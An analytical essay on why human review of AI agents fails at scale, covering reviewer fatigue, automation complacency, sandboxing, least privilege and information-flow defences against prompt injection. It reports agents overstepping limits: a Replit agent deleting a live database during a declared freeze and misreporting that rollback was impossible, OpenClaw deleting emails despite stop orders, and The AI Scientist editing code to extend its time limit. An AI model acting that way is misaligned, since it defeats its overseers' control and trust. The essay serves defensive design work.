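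This reviewer's reliability averages slightly less than half when all 125 actions are escalated. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread, about 52% would get through. Turan's simulation gives 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the order. The best threshold escalates 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through.

| Capacity | Best escalation share | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
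|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a person to review fewer actions can make the system safer. When the gate escalates mostly safe actions, the reviewer is already tired by the time the dangerous ones arrive. An extra review is never worthless in itself, since even an exhausted reviewer in the formula catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, but it does harm when it delays the review of a dangerous action. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, reviewing the safe ones afterwards would do no harm. That is seldom possible because actions arrive while the agent is working, so the benefit of escalating less depends on a risk score good enough to identify the safe actions beforehand.

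Turan's simulation used 125 actions and an assumed fatigue curve, with no human reviewers. Turan says the advantage of escalating less follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous by Turan's labels, whereas most real prompts are probably routine. The fatigue formula also leaves out the low-prevalence effect and any recovery after a break.

The labels are debatable too. Turan had a language model judge the same actions in three roles with different attitudes to risk. Agreement between the roles was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model called 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Some of the dangerous actions that the simulation counts as let through would therefore be acceptable to another reviewer.

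As Turan acknowledges, the model greatly overestimates how reliable reviewers are. Its reviewer starts with perfect reliability and never falls below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. If real reviewers are like those testers, choosing the right escalation share will recover little, because their reliability is low from the start.

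### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Turan's reviewer tires over a single run of requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the long term too, because using AI systems gradually weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise them.

The argument starts with the user, who must pursue a goal, judge each proposed action and foresee its consequences while the agent produces more text than anyone can read. People respond by paying less attention to what they approve. They also lose skill and awareness, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and newcomers may never acquire the skill.

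Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems, which had no equivalent in Bainbridge's plants. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This would create a feedback loop in which worse oversight produces agents that are harder to oversee.

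The evidence for these steps is uneven. The position paper reports no experiment of its own. It can draw on decades of research on short-term inattention, and Anthropic's figures fit that research reasonably well. It also cites a study of experienced developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the figure for plans less encouraging, since a developer who scrutinises a plan may then stop checking whether the agent follows it.

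The evidence for lasting damage is thinner. Much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and some of it is self-reported. It seems plausible that someone who only approves orders will forget how to buy, but showing this would require following approvers for months and comparing them with buyers who still do the work. The authors call the feedback loop a potential one.

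They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. But settings data from Claude Code suggest that people are already adapting, often by turning the prompts off.

### Friction, rotation and practice

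Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. Those that concern the reviewer's own attention and skill mainly involve deliberate friction, changes of task, or practice.

Deliberate friction makes people think before approving. For example, a buyer might write down a reasonable quantity before seeing what the agent ordered, or answer a question about what assumption the approval rests on. A simple delay probably isn't enough, though the evidence conflicts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect in several ways, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Neither helped people find more rare targets. But Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forced delays did reduce the shift in criterion. Writing down a quantity takes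 more thought than waiting, and it may work better. However, Mitchell and colleagues note early signs that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, and users can often disable prompts they dislike.

Wolfe and colleagues succeeded only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also raised the number of false alarms, as the invented example suggests it would, because a lower threshold catches more bad orders but also rejects more good ones. Planted test cases rest on a similar idea, and the evidence for them is mixed. Probe trials seem to help in some searches, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted catch trials did not improve on double screening.

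Changing tasks has better support, at least against complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency, and presents a computer model that reproduces the effect. In that work, the operator benefits from doing the task by hand for a while. Moving a buyer from the glove agents to the toner agents would not provide this, because the buyer would still only be approving requests. The buyer would need to choose some suppliers and draft some orders personally. Regular breaks are simpler, and Mackworth's results support them for long watches, but there is little reason to think they would make a buyer expect more bad orders.

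Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice and instruction do not cure complacency or automation bias. Their finding counts against courses that teach people to notice their own lapses, which Mitchell and colleagues propose among other measures, but not against regular unaided work that keeps up people's knowledge of the job. A buyer who still negotiates with suppliers may be just as inclined to click "approve", but will at least recognise a bad price when looking at one.

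All these measures to improve reviewing also take up reviewing time. If writing down a quantity adds one minute to each two-minute review, fan-out in the purchasing department falls from 15 to about 10, and 500 agents need about 50 buyers at a time instead of 34. If those buyers also spend a quarter of their hours on their own orders, the number rises to about 65. A manager will see that cost immediately in the wage bill, but the bad orders that inattentive buyers approve may go unnoticed for months.

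## Whether attention is the limit

Review can fail even when the reviewer is rested and has no backlog. In Anthropic's experiment, more than four in five testers approved a dangerous command when they had seen few earlier prompts. If buyers approve bad orders for reasons other than lack of attention, hiring more buyers will help much less than one would expect from fan-out alone.

### The argument, premise by premise

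The argument that attention is the limit has three premises:

1. Oversight needs judgement.
2. Judgement needs attention.
3. Each person has a fixed amount of attention.

Each agent therefore gets less oversight as the number of agents grows. A buyer who can just keep up with 15 agents would have one minute for each order from 30 agents and less than four seconds for each order from 500.

The first premise is true of review, but a person who issues a read-only key makes one judgement that covers every later action. The argument's conclusion follows only if every action needs its own judgement. The argument therefore supports a limit on review, which is all the first claim covers, but not a limit on oversight in general.

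The third premise seems safe for any one person. The second is true but easy to misread, because attention is necessary for judgement without being sufficient. A buyer stops a bad order only if several things go right:

chance of stopping a bad order = chance that the buyer reads it properly × chance that the screen shows the fault × chance that the buyer recognises the fault × chance that a refusal takes effect in time

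Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. As an invented example, suppose the chances are 50%, 60%, 50% and 100%. The buyer then stops 15% of bad orders. Attention is scarce in this department, so hiring enough buyers to read every order properly would double this to 30%. The other 70% would get through even with unlimited attention.

### Four other limits

The other factors in the formula correspond to limits on understanding, information, authority and speed. Each limit has a test that helps distinguish it from a shortage of attention.

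| Limit | Test | Example from the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Would the reviewer decide correctly with unlimited time? | The buyer doesn't know which gloves resist acid |
| Information | Does the reviewer see what the agent did, or only a summary? | The screen shows the total but not the supplier |
| Authority | Can the reviewer refuse without penalty, and does the stop command work? | A manager marks buyers down for rejecting orders |
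| Speed | Is the harm done before anyone could read the request? | Orders go out first and appear on the screen afterwards |

Attention is the limit if the same person, with the same knowledge, screen and powers, would have caught the fault with more time or fewer other requests to review.

Passi and Singh (2026) divide the problem similarly in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. In the agent systems they have observed, builders mostly provide ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt often takes less work to build than a record of the agent's actions that users can understand.

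The other limits partly reduce to attention, since people need time to learn things and to read records. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a one-line answer. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Showing the reviewer the whole log would replace the information limit with an attention limit.

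The reduction works less well for understanding, because a buyer can't learn chemistry in the middle of a review, even when the queue is short. It doesn't work at all for authority, because more reading can't fix a broken stop command.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write and run software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

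The agent went ahead without asking, so Lemkin had no request to read. He seems not to have been watching, since according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project and found the data gone. Even if he had been watching, he could probably have done little, because deleting a database rarely takes long. The agent later said in an apology that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", though an agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence.

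Lemkin had noticed the warning signs. He had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though Tom's Hardware reported that he still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day. He discovered the deletion the next day. If he had been more cautious, he might have kept the agent away from live data, but reading its output more closely would not have prevented the deletion.

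Speed was the limit here because the platform ran the command without waiting for approval. If it had waited for a click, Lemkin could have taken as long as he liked, and the outcome would have depended on whether he read and understood the command. He would presumably have refused a request labelled "delete the live database", but he might have found the same request harder to recognise as a line of code, as many of Anthropic's testers apparently did.

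Attention would have helped after the deletion. According to the agent's output, a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin seemed to believe this, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin later recovered the data. He told Fortune that if he had better understood how unreliable such statements were, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the claim that the data was lost.

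In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues instead that people authorise tasks and systems check individual operations, while the harm appears in the overall outcome. Someone could approve forty-seven operations in a row without ever approving their combined effect. This is a real problem, and it can be treated as an information limit, since each prompt shows one step but not where the steps lead. But Huang's account fits the Replit case rather poorly. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, and the deletion was harmful in itself, so checking that one operation would have been enough.

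### The email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent began wiping the inbox, and that Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words each time. She then ran to the Mac mini running the agent and ended its processes by hand. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

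Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, understood it and tried to intervene. But she lacked effective authority over the agent at that point, because her stop command did not work. The orders she sent from her phone seem to have reached the agent only as more text for the model to process. Ending the processes worked because it shut down the harness.

The earlier failure is harder to classify. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during *context compaction*, which shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. Fortune (2026) reported that the full inbox was too large for the "check with me" prompts she had used on a small test inbox. If so, her approval requirement existed only as text that had dropped out of the model's input, and rereading her instruction would not have revealed the loss.

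PC Gamer quoted Yue as calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying she had grown overconfident after the workflow had succeeded on the test inbox for weeks. She needed to understand the agent well enough to foresee that a larger inbox would change its behaviour. More attention should cure automation complacency, which her account resembles, but closer attention during those weeks would mostly have shown her an agent that followed its instructions. Her job suggests that expertise in AI does not guarantee the understanding she needed.

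Replit and the email agent's user ended up with very different protection. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the email agent wrote that it had stored a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. That rule is another written instruction, and it can fail as the first one did unless other software enforces it.

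### Right answers from the wrong method

Two famous accidents are weak evidence of how often each limit matters. Press reports probably overstate how common failures of speed and authority are compared with failures of attention, because an agent that ignores a stop command makes a good news story, while a buyer who approves a bad order without reading it may never learn of the mistake.

Passi and Singh studied less dramatic failures through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. The agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong.

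In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds and then averages the results across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the agent's numbers fell within the test's tolerance.

A reviewer who saw only those numbers could have studied them for a week without finding anything wrong. The team found the error by examining how the agent had produced them, and recognised it because they knew the method. More attention would have helped only a reviewer who also knew the method and had the record of the agent's work. Even that reviewer might have accepted the numbers if they didn't have enough time.

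Another possible error involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label moves by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. To catch the error, a reviewer would need to know that the two languages differ and that the agent had used both, so they could miss it through a lack of either understanding or information.

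The evidence comes from one laboratory, whose team reviews agents' work with unusual care because that is its research project. The fieldwork shows that these failures occur and how people find them, but not how common they are. It suggests a better test than counting approvals. A company could plant known faults and vary one thing at a time, giving some reviewers more time, others the full record and others a specialist to consult. If extra time made little difference, attention would not be the main limit for that work.

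### Reviewers who could already refuse

Governments were relying on human review of algorithms before companies began running agents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green concludes that most research gives little reason to think people can provide the protection these policies promise.

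The officials in Green's examples often had the authority to disagree with the algorithm. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number detained. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, who did not have to follow a live facial recognition system, judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. In experiments, explaining an algorithm's output did not improve how people used it, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations.

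Green attributes the problem mainly to a mismatch of skills. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction unaided. More review time would not remove this limit, because it is a limit of understanding. However, Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises comments on Gmail account bans in which Green mentioned reviewers' tight schedules as well as their possible lack of skill at evaluating such decisions.

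This evidence should be applied to agents with some care. A buyer can look up the price of gloves, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Judges may also have made some of their overrides because they care more about avoiding one dangerous release than about average accuracy. The results are also mixed, since Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The critique therefore applies most strongly where the reviewer has no independent fact to check.

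Green's other criticism is about responsibility. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen it. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who can more easily take the blame for harm than prevent it. Similarly, a buyer at a company may be free to reject any single order but have no power to stop using an agent that keeps producing bad ones.

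### What a structural constraint can replace

More attention would probably not have prevented the database deletion or the loss of Yue's instruction, and it would have done little for many of the officials Green describes. It would have corrected Lemkin's belief that his data was lost, and it helped the biologists, who had the records and knew the method. The first claim is true of capacity, since enough agents will overwhelm any group of reviewers. But it only partly explains why review fails today, and it is mostly wrong about the two best-known accidents.

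Structural constraints help most with the problem of speed. If the agent has no access to the live database, it doesn't matter how quickly it can issue a command or whether anyone is looking. Holding a command until a reviewer approves it also works, but it depends on the reviewer's attention and understanding.

Structural constraints can also give overseers authority. A stop button that ends the agent's process or cancels its credentials works whatever the model outputs. A spending cap can make it easier for a junior buyer to block an order, because the buyer no longer has to defy a manager in person. These controls depend on the agent being unable to alter them. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, in which experiments exceeded their time limit and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

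Constraints can save people's attention, but they can't replace understanding, because designers can build in only what they already know. The biologists could make software reject any results file that lacked a separate average for each fly. That check would catch the error in every later run without taking up anyone's attention. But they could write the check only because they knew the method and had seen an agent depart from it.

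A very broad constraint can partly avoid this problem. A read-only key blocks every change to a database, including changes that nobody in the company would have recognised as dangerous. But it also blocks useful changes, and to allow those, someone has to be able to tell them from harmful ones, either when writing the rule or when reviewing the request.

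## Why structural constraints scale, and where they do not

A database that rejects writes from a read-only key works the same way for five hundred agents as for one, and nobody has to watch. In the early 1970s, as organisations began to share one computer among many people with different permissions, engineers worked out when this kind of protection is reliable. The owner of a shared computer could not predict what each user's programs would do, so the machine had to limit what they could reach. A company that runs agents is in a similar position.

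### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to make this safe, even if one user was malicious and could run any program. The panel favoured a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each protected item, and entries such as "read" or "write".

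The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

1. It always runs, so that no program can reach anything without a check.
2. It is tamper-proof.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used them to explain why a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635, was unsafe. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

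The third requirement is easy to overlook because a large, complicated checker may work well in daily use. Anderson argued that nobody could know whether such a checker worked in every case. The teams that tried to break into computers in those years had always succeeded, and a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had found no way in. A list of approved suppliers and the few lines of code that enforce it can meet this requirement, but a language model that reviews orders can't. This is one reason to judge automated reviewers by different standards.

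The reference monitor also depends on things outside it, such as a way to identify who is making each request. If all the purchasing agents log in with the same key, the ordering system can't tell them apart, so it can't apply a limit to any one of them.

### Least privilege, safe defaults and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three apply most directly to agents.

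*Least privilege* means every program and user has only the permissions its job requires. The agent that buys gloves needs to check the glove stock and order from glove suppliers, but it doesn't need access to the payroll. Denying that access limits the damage from any mistake the agent might make, including mistakes nobody has thought of.

*Fail-safe defaults* means the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this on the grounds that mistakes are easier to notice. If someone forgets to put a good supplier on a list of approved suppliers, the system refuses an order and a buyer soon finds out. If the system instead blocks only suppliers on a banned list, an order to a fraudulent supplier missing from that list goes through, and nothing in normal use reveals the mistake.

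*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access. For agents, this means there must be no way to take a controlled action without passing the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

### Four constraints on an agent

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that applies these ideas. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the current project. The commands reach the network through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved sites. The same limits cover any program the agent starts.

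The sandbox mainly guards against *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions in a web page or file as if they came from its user. The sandbox has to limit both network and file access, because a hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys over an unrestricted network, or use unrestricted file access to break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine, so the sandbox does not provide complete mediation. To restrict these as well, users have to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine.

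A narrow credential limits what an agent can do with a service it is allowed to use. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds a limited key that works only with a separate proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch set up for it, and then adds the real key to the user's code on GitHub, which the agent never holds. The purchasing department could similarly use a key that works only for buying gloves from listed suppliers.

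A rate limit, like a spending cap, has to track what the agent has already done. Basin, Jugé and colleagues analyse a rule of this type in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, which blocks all logins for a fixed time after a failed one. The monitor can enforce this rule even though it can't prevent the failed login or control the passage of time. It only has to observe both and be able to block the next login.

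In the purchasing department, a limit of four orders an hour per agent would not affect normal work, since each agent places two. If an agent malfunctioned and repeatedly placed a $500 order, it could spend at most $2,000 an hour. The limit would apply to good and bad orders alike, but it would give a buyer on the loop time to notice the problem. Even with a daily cap of $2,000 each, 500 agents could spend a million dollars a day, so the department also needs a cap on their combined spending.

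### What review and constraints cost

Suppose *N* agents each send *r* requests an hour, and a person needs *s* minutes to review one. Then:

cost of review = *N* × *r* × *s* minutes per hour

In the purchasing department, *r* and *s* are both 2, which gives the familiar 4*N* minutes. A structural constraint costs something to build, *B*. Someone also has to maintain it, and this takes an amount of work *u* for each of the *K* kinds of action it covers. Finally, people have to review whatever it escalates. If *x* is the escalation share:

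cost of a constraint = *B* + *K* × *u* + *N* × *r* × *x* × *s*

*B* is a single payment and the other two terms recur. The number of agents appears only in the last term.

This example uses invented figures to compare the terms. Building the constraint takes 120 hours. The agents make ten kinds of purchase, and each kind needs two hours of upkeep a month. The constraint escalates one order in ten, and the agents run for 160 hours a month. The table shows the hours of human work per month, excluding the time spent building the constraint.

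| Agents | People review every order | Constraint escalates 10% | Constraint escalates nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| 5 | 53 | 25 | 20 |
| 50 | 533 | 73 | 20 |
| 500 | 5,333 | 553 | 20 |

With two agents, the company would do better to read the orders. With five, the constraint saves 28 hours a month and makes up for the time spent setting it up in a little over four months. With 500, that takes about four hours.

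The third column also shows the limit of this advantage. At 500 agents, review takes 533 of the 553 hours, and review hours double whenever the number of agents doubles. A constraint that escalates some cases reduces the human load only by a constant factor. One buyer can handle 15/*x* agents, which gives the earlier figure of 150 when *x* is 0.1 and 1,500 when it is 0.01. Beyond that, the company has to hire another buyer. Only a constraint that decides every case itself eliminates the review hours.

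The second claim, that structural constraints scale where review does not, is therefore too broad. It holds for constraints that refuse outright, but for constraints that escalate, it holds only if *x* keeps falling as the company adds agents. That could happen if new agents do much the same work as the old ones and buyers turn their repeated decisions into rules, but it takes deliberate effort.

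The figure of 150 agents also assumes that an escalated order takes two minutes to review, like any other. The orders that a rule can't decide are probably the difficult ones, and if they take six minutes each, one buyer can handle only 50 agents. But escalation might help the buyer find the bad orders. Suppose 10 orders in 1,000 are bad and the rule approves 900 good ones. The buyer then reviews the other 100, of which 10 are bad, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. This benefit disappears if the rule approves the bad orders too, because then no person sees them.

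The formula leaves out the harm done by refusing orders outright. When the system wrongly refuses an order for gloves, a department runs out of them. Its manager may then phone the purchasing office. If a buyer fixes the problem, the order has been escalated to a person after all, and the review has taken longer than if the system had escalated it at the start.

### How much sandboxing reduces the prompts

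Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. If the purchasing department achieved the same reduction, *x* would be 0.16 and one buyer could handle about 94 agents instead of 15.

The figure deserves some caution because Anthropic published it when launching the feature and did not say how many people it covered, over what period, or how their work compared with other programmers' work. More importantly, it counts prompts, not harm. The sandbox removes a prompt by letting the command run inside the boundary, where the agent can still damage the project it is working on. Programmers can often tolerate this risk because they keep earlier versions of their files. A purchasing department has no equivalent way to undo an order that a supplier has already shipped.

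The boundary can also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for hard limits on files, networks and execution rather than reliance on prompts alone, but had to revise its designs after failures, some of which occurred along network routes that the rules allowed. Any data an agent can read may leave through an approved site.

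### Upkeep grows with variety

The workload formula gives a low figure for constraints partly because it fixes *K*, the number of kinds of task, at ten kinds of purchase, however many agents there are. If every new agent does a new kind of task, *K* grows with *N*, the number of agents. If each kind of task needs two hours of upkeep a month, 500 agents doing 500 kinds of task would need 1,000 hours a month.

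The complaint is practical as well as theoretical. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Anthropic has a reason to stress this drawback, since the post introduces an automated reviewer as the more convenient option, but the sandbox being criticised is also Anthropic's own.

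CaMeL, a design for protecting agents from prompt injection, gives an example of this upkeep. In CaMeL, a planning model writes a program for the task before it sees any outside data, so that nothing in the data can change the plan. The model therefore has to know in advance what each tool's output will look like, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output when it arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks left this information out, and that the protected agents were not reasonably useful until the researchers added it. The paper calls adding it a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

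That fits the formula, since the amount of work depends on the number of tools and a hundred agents can share the result. But "one-time" seems optimistic outside a benchmark, because suppliers and software companies change their systems without asking.

Even when every agent needs its own rules, a constraint may still be worth having. Reviewing all of one agent's orders takes nearly 11 hours a month. A rule that escalates a tenth of them saves 9.6 of those hours, so it saves time overall as long as its upkeep takes less than that. But the total time required still grows in proportion to the number of agents, as it does with full review. Constraints scale best for large numbers of similar agents. They help much less with a small group of agents that each do many different things, and many office workers may want to use agents that way.

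### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements can't be turned into run-time rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved a limit of this kind for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way, as does a harness that checks each tool call.

Such a monitor knows what the program has done and what it is about to do. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

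- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't wait to see whether things improve.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*. Each one requires that some particular bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that no monitor of this type can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

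One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" the first time the program reads one, and from then on blocks every attempt to send. A company could use the same rule to stop an agent from emailing anyone after it has opened a confidential price list.

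Basin and colleagues later showed that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. They distinguish actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A deadline is a safety property because everyone can see when it has passed, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

| Policy for the purchasing agents | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
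| No orders to unlisted suppliers | Yes | The order itself shows the violation |
| At most four orders an hour | Yes | A count of recent orders is enough |
| Every department gets its gloves eventually | No | However long the wait has been, a later order could still end it |
| Every department gets its gloves within three days | No | The monitor can't stop the clock or make the supplier deliver |
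| A supplier's email has no influence on which supplier the agent chooses | Not exactly | It depends on what the agent would have ordered without the email |

A monitor cannot enforce "buy what the department needs" because an order for forty boxes of gloves looks the same whether the department wanted forty boxes or four. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule based only on commands must either allow or forbid that deletion for everyone.

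Forbidding an action for everyone is often reasonable. As Schneider points out, a rule stricter than the policy still enforces the policy, though it also blocks some useful actions, as a read-only key does. In the extreme case, a rule that permits nothing satisfies every safety property but is useless.

Rules of this kind also combine well. Several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so the department can add a spending cap without redesigning the supplier list. This helps constraints scale, although each addition may block a few more good orders.

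### Agents that keep track of their data

The last policy in the table, about the supplier's email, has led to much recent work. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data as it moves through a system. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. Before an agent takes a consequential action, the system checks whether the decision came only from trusted data. Once an agent has read a supplier's email, its next order fails this check, and the system blocks the order or sends it to a person.

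This rule is stricter than the policy, since it stops the order even if the email had no influence on it. To keep the rule from blocking nearly everything, designers put untrusted text in sealed *variables*, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading, much as an assistant can forward an unopened letter.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strictness of earlier designs reduced the task completion rate by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. But it argues that the comparison with unprotected agents was unfair, because the protected agents had to finish without any human approvals, while the results for the unprotected agents effectively assumed that a person would approve everything.

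They also propose counting approvals. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with an agent without it, with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is also given the labels and policies that apply, so it can account for them when planning. It completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES, an earlier design, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On a second benchmark, WASP, where no task requires the agent to act on the contents of untrusted data, it needed no approvals.

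For the buyer with 15 agents, cutting approvals by a factor of 1.9 would raise the limit to about 28 agents at best, far below the 94 suggested by Anthropic's sandboxing figure. The two figures measure different things, but a company planning for a tenfold reduction should know that published results vary this widely.

Part of PRUDENTIA's gain comes from changing what the person approves. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks. The agent can ask the user once to *endorse* the email, which marks it as trusted, instead of asking for approval of each task. This saves a lot of time, but a single careless click now covers ten actions, and the user has to spot any planted instruction by reading the email. Kolluri and colleagues did not test how well people do this. They counted the approvals in successful runs without attacks and assumed that a person would grant them.

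The design guarantees that an outsider's text can't trigger a consequential action without approval, provided the labels and policies are right. But it trusts the user, the tools and the planning model, so it offers little protection from an agent that goes wrong by itself. The Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database seems to have acted without outside prompting. A check for untrusted data would probably have allowed the deletion, whereas a read-only credential would have stopped it.

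### Rules that people loosen

A constraint no longer protects anyone once someone has loosened it, and many Claude Code users have loosened the prompts for shell commands. For example, a user who allows the Python interpreter, seemingly a single tool, allows any program the agent can write in Python, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

Anthropic's figures for such broad rules, 5% for any command and 43% for interpreters, could be shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly all of the 49.5% who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection in the first case, and about half did in the second. Either way, few of these users can have been judging each command on its merits.

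The software makes constraints easy to loosen. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions that agents can offer to remember a user's choice to reduce approvals and the fatigue they cause. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about remembered checks apply here, because a user who has looked at one harmless script and clicked "don't ask again" may have approved every later script before it was written.

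Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that, besides asking whether someone has access to a file, one has to ask whether they can change its permissions, then whether they can change who may change those permissions, and so on. In Claude Code, the person who can loosen the rule is often the person the prompts interrupt.

One remedy is to give the authority to somebody else. Administrators can set the default mode for a whole organisation. Claude Code's automatic mode also suspends the broadest of the users' own rules until the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete. In the purchasing department, the finance office could control the list of suppliers, so that a buyer in a hurry could not add one.

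This works only if the finance office is quick. If adding a supplier takes two weeks, buyers will find another way to pay. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *psychological acceptability* is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

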